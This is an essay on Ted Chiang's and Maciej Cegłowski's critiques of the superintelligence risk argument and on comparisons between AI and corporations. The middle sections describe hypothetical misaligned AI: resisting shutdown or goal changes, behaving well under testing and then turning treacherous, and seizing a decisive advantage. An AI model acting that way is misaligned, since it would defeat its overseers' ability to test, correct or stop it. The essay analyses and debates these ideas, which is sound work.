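# Superintelligence as a Self-Portrait of Silicon Valley: The Critiques of Ted Chiang and Maciej Cegłowski

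## The feared machine and its two critics

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. Since the early 2000s some philosophers and computer scientists, most prominently Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, have argued that such a system could wipe out humanity without malice, simply because people stood in the way of its goal. During the 2010s some people in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, came to believe the argument. Two of its best-known critics, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, came from outside AI research. Both suspected that people in the technology industry had given an imagined machine their own habits and then become afraid of it.

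### Paperclips and strawberries

The standard illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because that is its only goal. Bostrom (2003) used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used it to warn against assuming that an artificial mind would want roughly what a human wants, an assumption he thought led to many mistakes. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity forever, with no wish to free itself, or it might care only about making as many paperclips as possible and fight any attempt to change its goal. Later in the paper, he used the example to show the danger of an engineering error. Well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in the goal system, and their machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

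In the same paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, whether it runs on one computer or many. His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it is good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations because they are too loosely integrated to be a single intellect, which is relevant to Chiang's later comparison between the machine and the company.

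By 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the example had become grimmer. In an interview that September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he gave the machine two reasons to get rid of people. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously help. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it cannot be quite certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it spends resources on checking them repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine loses nothing it values by continuing, and no other action scores higher, it will keep testing and keep acquiring the means to test. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book,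 makes the same point with ten paperclips. The argument assumes a machine that strictly maximizes expected value and gives no weight to effort. Human beings do not work this way, and engineers do not have to build machines that do.

Musk's version replaces the paperclips with strawberries. He told it to the journalist Maureen Dowd for an April 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, and Chiang (2017) retold it that December in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. An AI is given the job of picking strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more effectively, and eventually decides to maximize its output by destroying civilization and covering the entire surface of the Earth with strawberry fields, with human extinction as a side effect.

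The logic is the same as in Bostrom's example, but Bostrom chose paperclips because the goal is arbitrary, and nobody would order a universe of them. A strawberry picker is a product, presumably with an owner who wants more output, so it is much easier to see a business in it. In his essay, Chiang discusses only this version and doesn't mention Bostrom or paperclips.

### The argument in four steps

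A story about strawberries invites the reply that nobody would be so foolish. Behind the story there is an argument, which Bostrom spread over several chapters of his book and never set out formally. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). With the possibility of superintelligence written in as a step of its own, it runs roughly as follows:

1. **Possibility.** People could build a superintelligence.
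2. **The orthogonality thesis.** Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
3. **Instrumental convergence.** Very different goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.
4. **Decisive advantage.** The first superintelligence could gain a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else.

Human beings consist of useful atoms and depend on many more resources around them. Combined with the earlier steps, this implies that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that end in human extinction. Even if all four steps are sound, they show that extinction is a serious possibility without establishing how likely it is.

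Step 1 is the least contested. Cegłowski himself laid out the grounds for it with little sign of resistance in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his website Idle Words. Thinking minds exist, since people have them. The brain is ordinary matter, so in principle engineers could copy what it does. Nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level, and computer hardware can still get smaller and faster. He drew a comparison with a cheetah and a motorcycle. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly and first had to produce people, who then built one. Engineers may likewise be able to build minds that evolution could never produce on its own.

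Most newcomers balk at step 2 because they expect a being clever enough to overpower humanity to notice that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. Bostrom answered that by "intelligence" he meant only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that someone can have plenty of this skill and still want something strange. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also drew on David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, knowledge alone would not give a machine kinder aims.

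The orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. Bostrom allowed for exceptions in extreme cases. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He was also explicit that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not which goals engineers would in practice give a machine, deliberately or by accident. On that question he had only an opinion, though a plausible one, that simple goals such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its makers, or people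 in general, want. Orthogonality by itself shows only that misaligned systems can be very intelligent.

Step 3 explains why a harmless-looking goal would not keep a machine harmless. Suppose a system's only aim is to calculate the digits of pi. Even without fearing death, it has a reason to stay on, because it would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its aim, because a machine with a different aim would calculate fewer digits too. It has further reasons to become smarter, to improve its technology, and to acquire raw materials, since matter and energy can be turned into computers. Bostrom discussed all five of these reasons, and they apply equally to goals involving paperclips or strawberries.

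The strength of these reasons depends on the circumstances, though popular accounts tend to omit this. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. One that lacks efficient ways to turn raw matter into something useful, or that has rivals as strong as itself, may lose more than it gains by expanding. The frightening version, in which the machine gathers resources without limit, applies mainly to an agent with no serious opposition, so much of the threat in step 3 depends on step 4.

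Step 4 requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom argues that a machine's makers could not rely on testing to stop it from getting that far, because a machine with bad goals would also have reason to behave well under test in order to be released. He calls its later change in behavior the "treacherous turn", in a passage of his book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The turn need not involve a long deception. An AI's goal might be to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do so only by being helpful and making money. Once it is capable enough, it discovers that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better.

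Danaher found this superficially plausible but troubling. If a dangerous machine would behave like a safe one until it was too late, no amount of good behavior can rule out the danger, and such a machine may already exist and be waiting. He expected that Bostrom, if pressed, would accept a long record of good behavior as some evidence of safety, but he found no such concession in the chapter. This is a weakness in the argument as Bostrom first presented it, because a theory that explains away all reassuring evidence is hard to test. Cegłowski would make the same complaint.

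### Where the intelligence explosion comes in

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI improves its ability to improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one.

Cegłowski gave his audience a comic version. A team builds a robot that tells jokes. It is bad at this at first, but it improves and begins to help redesign itself. While the researchers are home for the weekend, the robot improves its own ability to improve things. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, and eventually everyone else does too.

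Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on any of this. Engineers could reach superintelligence through decades of slow, ordinary work. Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of mind and goal are possible, so the speed of development does not affect it. Instrumental convergence applies to any competent planner with a goal, however quickly it was developed.

Speed matters a great deal in step 4. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that AI might go from roughly human level to full superintelligence very quickly, perhaps in days rather than years. If that happened, whoever had the first superintelligent system would have no close rival. If it took twenty years instead, several companies and governments would probably have comparable systems throughout, and none could simply overrule the others.

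In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier post from the same reading group, readers of the book argued about the size of the jump. They started from an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too strict, since a project need not outproduce the world if it can take over a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies, or is unusually good at stealing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the project with only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a firm that rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing other people's. He agreed with Bostrom that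 very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with a few hundred men each, and others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies had contributed heavily to those victories.

Christiano's arithmetic is hard to refute for a single project that grows at an ordinary pace. It does not rule out other routes to the same end, such as many AI systems acting together or people gradually handing over control for convenience. Those routes would need a separate argument, which the four steps do not include.

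Some later versions of the story include an intelligence explosion, although neither of Bostrom's 2003 paperclip passages involves the machine improving itself. In CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a magazine-style retelling, the machine realizes that it could get more clips if it were smarter and starts upgrading its own algorithm. Musk's strawberry picker also redesigns itself. Cegłowski lists recursive self-improvement as the last of six premises that Bostrom's argument requires. So a successful objection to runaway self-improvement would remove the quickest way of reaching step 4 but leave the first three steps unaffected.

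### Zagreb, 2016, and BuzzFeed, 2017

Both critics wrote before the arrival of large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and now dominate the field. As of December 2026, these models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Cegłowski uses the example of Google Home, a voice assistant then just coming onto the market, and Chiang uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself.

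Cegłowski gave his talk on October 29, 2016, at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. He took the title of Bostrom's book and added a subtitle, "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The talk opens with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. After going through the six premises, Cegłowski considers them from two sides. The inside view judges a claim by its arguments; the outside view judges it by the kind of claim it is and the kind of people who make it. On the outside view, one could turn away robed strangers who predict the coming of a UFO, even without being able to answer their arguments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger he was mocking, counted eleven arguments of each kind in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The inside arguments range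 from the vagueness of the word "intelligence" to the long helplessness of every newborn mind. According to the outside arguments, the belief makes people grandiose, works on them like a religion, and leads to what he calls AI cosplay, in which they behave like the power-seeking machine they imagine. He compares them to nine-year-olds in a tent, scared by their own shadows on the canvas. Toward the end he likens the current understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy, and asks his audience to attend to surveillance and to the power that existing AI gives some people over others.

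Chiang's essay appeared on BuzzFeed News on December 18, 2017, in a series about the forces that shaped the year. Chiang was by then famous well beyond science fiction, because Denis Villeneuve had filmed one of his stories as *Arrival*. Musk had prompted the essay that summer by telling the National Governors Association that AI threatened the existence of human civilization. Chiang begins with the strawberry picker and says it does what every technology startup wants to do: grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He then introduces *insight*, his word for the ability to step back, recognize one's own pattern of behavior and ask whether it is a good idea. The imagined machine lacks it, and so, he says, do corporations. He also discusses the absence of regulation on the internet, the startup habit of praising disruption, and the market power of Google, Facebook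 and Amazon, which worries him far more than any machine "waking up". He finds it odd that people want to teach ethics to future AIs when nobody has managed to teach it to companies. His charge throughout is projection, which means attributing one's own traits to something else without noticing it. Unlike Cegłowski, he barely touches the technical premises. He comes closest when he asks why a machine that can solve any problem would never wonder about its own plan, which is a question about step 2.

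Chiang thinks the doomsayers' fears of AI are probably genuine, though he doubts that they correspond to a real threat. He rejects the theory that big technology companies spread these fears to distract the public from their own conduct. If that were true, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI.

Chiang's remedy is also milder than the essay's reputation suggests. He says outright that he is not asking companies to abandon capitalism completely. He wants them to practice it differently and to reconsider, as a person might after a blunt word from a friend or a therapist, whether a bigger market share is a good enough reason to ignore everything else. He does quote the saying, popularized by Fredric Jameson, that the end of the world is easier to imagine than the end of capitalism. Two days after the essay appeared,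 Salon (2017) carried an AlterNet report that presented him as asking what happens if "predatory capitalism" finally destroys life on Earth.

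## How far a corporation resembles a superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes corporations, but Chiang put them at the center of his essay. He saw four similarities between a technology company and the strawberry-picking AI. Both pursue a goal so single-mindedly that they overlook what might go wrong, try to grow until they have a monopoly, act without outside restraint, and harm people as a side effect, without malice.

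Chiang's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He writes that when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments directly from their earnings. Uber said it was disrupting the auto loan industry, but Chiang regards this as predatory lending. He illustrates the lack of restraint with John Perry Barlow's 1996 manifesto, which denied that governments had any jurisdiction over cyberspace. He sees a similar attitude in AI forecasters who tell doubters that the idea of an off switch would not apply to a superintelligence.

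The similarities Chiang describes correspond to parts of the technical argument. Companies with very different products all seek money and market share, which is an everyday form of instrumental convergence. Their side effects are a kind of misalignment. Their lack of restraint corresponds poorly to step 4, decisive advantage, because even an unregulated company has to deal with rivals, suppliers, customers and courts. The people Chiang criticizes have also compared superintelligence to a corporation. When Cegłowski objected that complex minds would have complex motives, MIRI asked readers to imagine a corporation trying to maximize its net present value, a simple goal that leads to complicated planning.

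### Artificial creatures and slow AIs

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) worked out the comparison five years before Chiang, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He took his definition of an agent from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Corporations fit this definition. They have goals and make plans. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads of their employees. They reason through business procedures, or by having one employee propose something that others check against the company's priorities. A large corporation is also distinct from any person in it. Apple, for example, was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

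Kuipers thought corporations have a drive to survive and explained it by natural selection. Companies that fail to protect their wealth disappear, so the ones that remain are good at protecting it. Bostrom instead derived self-preservation from reasoning. His pi-calculating machine has to work out that it should stay on, whereas a corporation can act to preserve itself without anyone in it having reasoned that way.

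Kuipers was more cautious than Chiang about calling corporations single-minded. He concluded that a company may lawfully consider other people as long as it can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. People who say the law obliges a company to put profit above everything often cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan ruling that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court also ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had protected their company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. But courts normally presume that directors are acting in the company's interest, and a 1985 ruling allowed a board fighting off a takeover to weigh the effects on customers, employees and the community. Many companies chase profit alone even though the law lets them consider other interests.

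He feared that corporations would subjugate humanity, with people surviving much as chickens and dairy cows do. He believed the risk of robots taking over was very small, and he was not trying to warn anyone about AI. Gizmodo's brief notice of the paper, *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist*, compared its abstract to the opening of a Charles Stross novel.

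Stross, a British science fiction writer, made the comparison in December 2017, within two weeks of Chiang's essay. In *Dude you broke the Future*, a keynote to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs and so dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. The later date is when a British law let people create a company by paying a registration fee instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk using the phrase "slow AIs" for corporations, a view its writer shared and also attributed to Chiang.

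Stross argued that every company, whatever it makes, has a second goal of bringing in revenue, because without revenue it goes bankrupt or a larger one takes it over. He called Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, both built on a design that maximizes the return to shareholders. In his longest example, he said the car industry begins to look like a paperclip maximizer when combined with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, though it is not a pure one on its own. Together these industries reshape cities and laws, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

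Some of Stross's own evidence counts against the likeness. In the 1950s a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted 60 years, and by 2017 the figure was under 20, largely because companies take each other over. So although many companies want to become monopolies, few remain one for long. Cars have also become much safer. They had no standard seat belts in the 1950s and no crumple zones in the 1970s, and Stross credited regulators with the improvement. He added that a real company, unlike the imagined machine, has several aims at once, including whatever its current boss wants.

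The philosopher Christian List gave the most careful version of this idea in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. An agent's hardware can be biological, electronic or organizational. He therefore treats companies, courts and states as a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is made up of people. He traces the parallel back at least to Lawrence Solum's 1992 work on legal personhood for AI.

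A company can act on a conclusion that none of its members holds, so "the company decided" is not always shorthand for what its members decided. List draws here on results that he and Philip Pettit had published earlier, and a made-up example shows the idea. Three directors must decide whether a ship is fit to sail, which requires sound doors, a rested crew and good weather. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each would privately keep the ship in port. But if the board votes on the conditions separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the ship sails.

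Not everyone accepts that groups are agents in their own right. Irina Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental research on how individuals coordinate, and she asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. The answer matters little for Chiang's purposes, because a ship that nobody wanted to send out can sink whether or not the board is an agent.

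### A cost that nobody counts

A numerical example shows the common structure. Suppose a firm makes a $10 profit on each unit it sells, and each unit does $15 of damage to people who are neither its owners nor its customers, perhaps by polluting their water. Every sale leaves society $5 worse off, but the firm keeps producing because its accounts show only the $10 gain. Economists call the damage an externality, and their textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm. With a tax of $15, the firm loses $5 on each unit, so it stops producing even though its only goal is still profit.

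An AI with an incomplete objective makes the same error. If its objective awards 10 points for each crate of strawberries but omits the 15 points of damage each crate does to people nearby, it will keep picking. A more intelligent AI would do more damage, because it would find ways to fill more crates. If the designers had included the damage in the objective, the AI would have stopped, as the firm did.

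The tax works only if someone can collect it. Suppose the firm can sometimes avoid paying by hiding output or influencing the inspectors. If the chance of paying is *p*, the expected tax on each unit is 15*p* dollars, and production remains profitable as long as *p* is below two-thirds. If the firm sells 1,000 units a year, it would be worth spending up to $10,000 a year to avoid the tax entirely.

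Companies do behave like this. Kuipers notes that some lobby to change the law, and some treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business. Stross described two ways regulation fails. Regulators may serve the industry they are supposed to control, often because only insiders understand it well enough to regulate it. Rules may also arrive too late. European rules requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, took effect in 2011, but Stross thought they would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He expected the law to cope even less well with true AIs, which could change too fast for it to keep up.

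If a machine were stronger than every government, *p* would be close to zero. Announcing a tax would only give it a reason to get rid of the tax collector. Its designers would have to identify every missing cost, including this one, and put them all into the objective before the machine became that strong. The corporation is a poor guide here because society can usually correct a company's bad goal afterward, so it has never had to write a perfect one.

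### What a large staff can and cannot do

How strong such a machine could be is a separate question from how it got its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, disputed the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Corporations, he wrote, are far better than any individual at work that many people can do in parallel. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the ones Boeing designs. But a company the size of Microsoft, asked to play the board game Go in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a famous game against the rest of the world.

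AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, compares corporations with superintelligence using Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved that term for groups far more capable than any that exist. They fall further short on speed and quality. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

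Speed can mean throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, or latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Suppose a project requires 1,000 hours of work, and 400 of those hours are steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Hiring more people can shrink the other 600 hours to almost nothing, but the project will still take 400 hours. Software that thought ten times as fast as a person could do those 400 hours of steps in 40. Large organizations are usually slower than their own employees because people also have to wait for approval. This slowness has helped governments, which are also slow, keep up with companies.

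A toy model shows the limit on quality. Let each person propose one idea, and let the quality of ideas follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. A team collects everyone's idea and uses the best. The expected quality of that idea is 100 plus 20 times a factor that depends only on the size of the team:

| People | Factor | Expected best idea |
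|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 197 |

A second person adds 11 points to the rating of the best idea. Going from 100 people to 1,000 adds about 15 and requires 900 more salaries. The best idea from a thousand people is still impressive, with a rating of about 165, which a person working alone would reach less than once in a thousand attempts. But a machine whose *average* idea rated 200 would do better than a million people choosing their best. In this model, hiring is a very expensive substitute for such a machine, but the model doesn't show that anyone could build one.

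The model also overestimates companies, because it treats everyone's ideas as independent. Colleagues have often read the same books and attended the same meetings. If half the variation in quality comes from something they all share, the expected best of 1,000 ideas falls from 165 to about 146, which is lower than for 100 independent people. It also assumes that the boss recognizes the best idea, but a good enough idea may look like a mistake to everyone with the power to approve it. If the boss's errors of judgment are as large as the differences between the ideas, the company's choice from 1,000 independent ideas will also average about 146.

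A reader who commented on the AISafety.info article questioned whether the limit is so firm, and suggested that a sufficiently clever organization of ordinary minds might be of higher quality than any of them. Science is some evidence for this, since generations of researchers have reached results that none could have reached alone. The toy model leaves out this kind of progress because its people never improve on each other's ideas, so it fits a slogan contest better than a laboratory.

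Yudkowsky adds that corporations hardly improve their own thinking. Few even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass confident managers. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas a machine might be able to rewrite its own algorithms. Whether that would set off an intelligence explosion is disputed.

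### Employees who would refuse

A corporation consists of people who have lives outside it. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world, but their staff might still balk at being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors maneuvering itself into pressing a button that would destroy everyone, themselves included, but companies seldom act in unison against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders.

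The law can deter crimes that would profit a company by punishing executives personally, because their interests differ from the company's. If a firm could profit by assassinating a rival's chief executive, most of the benefit would go to the firm, while the employee who arranged the killing would risk prison. A paperclip maximizer would have no such division of interests. It would accept any risk to any part of itself in exchange for more paperclips.

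This check works best against a sudden and visible catastrophe. Employees have gone along with a great deal of harm that came slowly or fell on people they never met. Each of them may also see only a small part of it. The directors in the ship example sent a dangerous vessel to sea, which they would never have done knowingly. So Yudkowsky's point is a strong reason to doubt that a company would deliberately exterminate humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would cause the side effects Chiang describes.

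Corporations also have rivals of about their own strength. A big company faces other big companies, alliances larger than itself, governments, public opinion and trading partners it cannot do without, and all of these consist of people who think as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky's machine might have no such rivals. If it learned to think 1,000 times faster than people while its nearest competitor was two months behind, it could do more than 160 years' worth of thinking before the competitor caught up. This assumes that the competitor would keep working at human speed. If several projects sped up together, the leader would still have rivals, as a company does.

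### Gilligan's Island and the rack of Einsteins

Cegłowski thought the whole debate overlooked how much of what people call human intelligence belongs to a civilization, with its accumulated knowledge and division of labor, and how little of it a lone genius has. In the talk on Idle Words, he recalled *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The Professor, one of the great minds of his time, can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a microchip.

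The researcher Katja Grace developed the same idea in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Nearly all of Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Grace inferred that a machine somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to produce technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

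This is a good objection to a single machine that is only a little better than a human. MIRI replied that it overlooks copying. In MIRI's picture, a server farm would have an Einstein on every blade (a thin computer that slides into a rack), so a single rack would hold several villages of them. They could share any new skill at once. Adding more would mean copying code, with no recruitment or training, and they could begin with everything humanity has already written down.

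The reply addresses the Professor's lack of colleagues better than his lack of tools. Stranded chip designers would also lack factories, suppliers and mines, which copying the designers would not provide. A machine connected to the economy is in a better position because it can pay people who have these things, but only if people let it. Grace thought AI systems would probably surpass humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, but that their power would also depend on whether society allowed them to own property, hold jobs and receive wages. If their earnings go to their owners, the systems themselves gain little.

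MIRI's rack of Einsteins resembles a corporation in having many workers who share knowledge and work in parallel, but it might lack employees who refuse to cooperate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman considered this possibility for software copies of human brains. Copies are easy to make, and Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called such groups superorganisms, a word that Stross also uses for companies. Workers in a human company, unlike bees in a hive, can resign or call the police. It is unclear whether copies would always cooperate, especially after they have spent time on different work, but a company of copies would lack much of the protection that Yudkowsky found in a company of people.

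### Why corporations have not already destroyed us

Grace also turned the comparison against the standard argument for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation" and changing little else. In her version, corporations tend to be goal-directed because goal-directed behavior is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a goal that captures everything people value. A company told to maximize revenue could be useful for a long time before it gained enough power to do blatant harm. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning that makes AI look deadly, corporations would end up controlling the future and leave it about as good as an empty universe.

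Yet people have lived with corporations for centuries without disaster, so an argument that predicts one from them seems to prove too much. Grace accepts that corporations cause real problems, but people generally manage to keep these under control, and many are glad that corporations exist.

Grace anticipated the replies that corporations consist of people, that they aren't smart enough, and that they pursue their goals too inconsistently. If such facts are what keep corporations safe, she wrote, then the argument about AI has to include them and show that they do not apply to AI. It would have to specify how capable and how consistent a system must be before a badly chosen goal becomes lethal. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not specify this. Chiang's comparisons don't either, since he describes what companies pursue and hardly discusses how much they can do.

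Defenders of the standard argument argue that corporations are safe because their abilities level off, while the abilities of AI systems might not. They point out that any one corporation employs a tiny share of humanity and becomes harder to coordinate as it grows, so it has no clear way of becoming stronger than everyone else put together. AI systems might have one, because people will keep building more capable systems as long as there are difficult things they want done.

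This is a substantial answer, and the table above supports part of it, since adding people to a company brings rapidly shrinking gains on some kinds of work. But it also concedes Grace's main point that bad goals and a desire for resources are not enough to make something an existential danger. The case now depends on how far AI abilities will exceed those of the people and machines opposing them, which is the question disputed in step 4.

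Another reply is that she picked the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that many people consider a serious threat to humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized enormous power over their own populations, with terrible results. These cases belong alongside Amazon in any study of what happens when a very capable organization pursues a bad goal. Kuipers had already grouped governments with companies, churches and unions.

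Governments have not ended the world either, so Grace's objection survives in a weaker form, but their record is much less reassuring than that of companies. Governments also make the companies' record harder to interpret. They do not let private firms keep nuclear weapons, and quite possibly some firms would have them if they could. Corporations may look fairly safe partly because governments, which are more powerful, have been watching them. If so, we can learn little from corporate history about an agent with nothing more powerful above it.

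### Corporations as the danger, the precedent or the lesson

People who accept the comparison draw different conclusions from it. Chiang concludes that corporations are the real danger. He says Google, Facebook and Amazon have already concentrated power in an anticompetitive way, and avoid antitrust action because they don't raise prices for consumers. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky calls this use of the analogy "derailing" unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. The word is unfriendly, but the logic is right, because the harm corporations do is no evidence that superintelligence will be safe. Chiang's complaint about monopolies also doesn't depend on the analogy.

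A more comforting conclusion is that AI will be no worse than corporations, which have come with a great rise in prosperity. Yudkowsky treats this as the fallacy of assuming that anything with a precedent must be harmless. Grace offers a version that is harder to dismiss, in which superintelligent systems try to maximize Amazon's market share more or less within the law. Everyone buys an incredible quantity of stuff and wonders whether it is too much, but murdering all of humanity is never the best way to sell more. This is plausible as long as the machines would do better by trading with humanity than by fighting it. That has always been true of corporations, but the history of companies with human employees can't establish that it will remain true of machines, or of firms that run on AI.

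The third and most practical use of the comparison is to draw on what people have learned from governing companies. List starts with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster. List calls this a responsibility gap and thinks the courts could have avoided it by holding the company itself responsible, along with any guilty individuals.

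List expects similar gaps in responsibility with AI. A system's designers, owners and operators may all take reasonable care, and the system may still do something terrible that none of them foresaw. They would still be answerable for their own part in it, but their shares might not add up to full responsibility for the harm. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made the system capable of moral reasoning and of responding to it, or if some person or organization has agreed in advance to take over its liability.

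*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, rejects both conditions. It argues that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because moral AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can fill the gap only if there are already independent grounds for holding the group that signs it responsible. Philosophers continued the discussion at the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* in July 2025. One speaker asked whether a group of both humans and AIs could be blameworthy, and the philosopher Kendy Hess gave a keynote on organizational structure as a form of AI technology.

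This seems the most useful lesson of the comparison for AI systems that companies and governments can still control. Liability gives the owner of a dangerous system a reason to test it and to pay for what it does, just as the $15 tax gives the polluter a reason to stop. List himself notes a difference that limits the lesson. A company cannot act unless some of its members do, so the law can always reach it through people, but an AI system may not need anyone once it is running. A court can still make the owner pay if the system causes an accident, but no liability agreement will stop a system that has become strong enough to ignore both the owner and the court.

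## Whether the fear is projection, and whether that would make it false

Chiang had an explanation for the likeness between the company and the imagined machine. He thought the people who fear the machine had modeled it on themselves. Chiang never laid the argument out step by step, but it has four parts:

1. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. The idea is so poorly defined that one could picture it in almost any form "with equal justification".
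2. Silicon Valley pictures one that will stop at nothing.
3. Silicon Valley's own billionaires stop at nothing.
4. So they took the picture from their own habits, and their fear reveals something about them, not about a real threat.

Chiang writes bluntly that Bill Gates and Elon Musk assume a superintelligent machine would stop at nothing because they took that attitude themselves. He is more careful about the threat itself, saying only that genuine fears need not reflect a real one, which is true of any fear. But he then says these fears reflect technologists' inability to think of moderation as a virtue.

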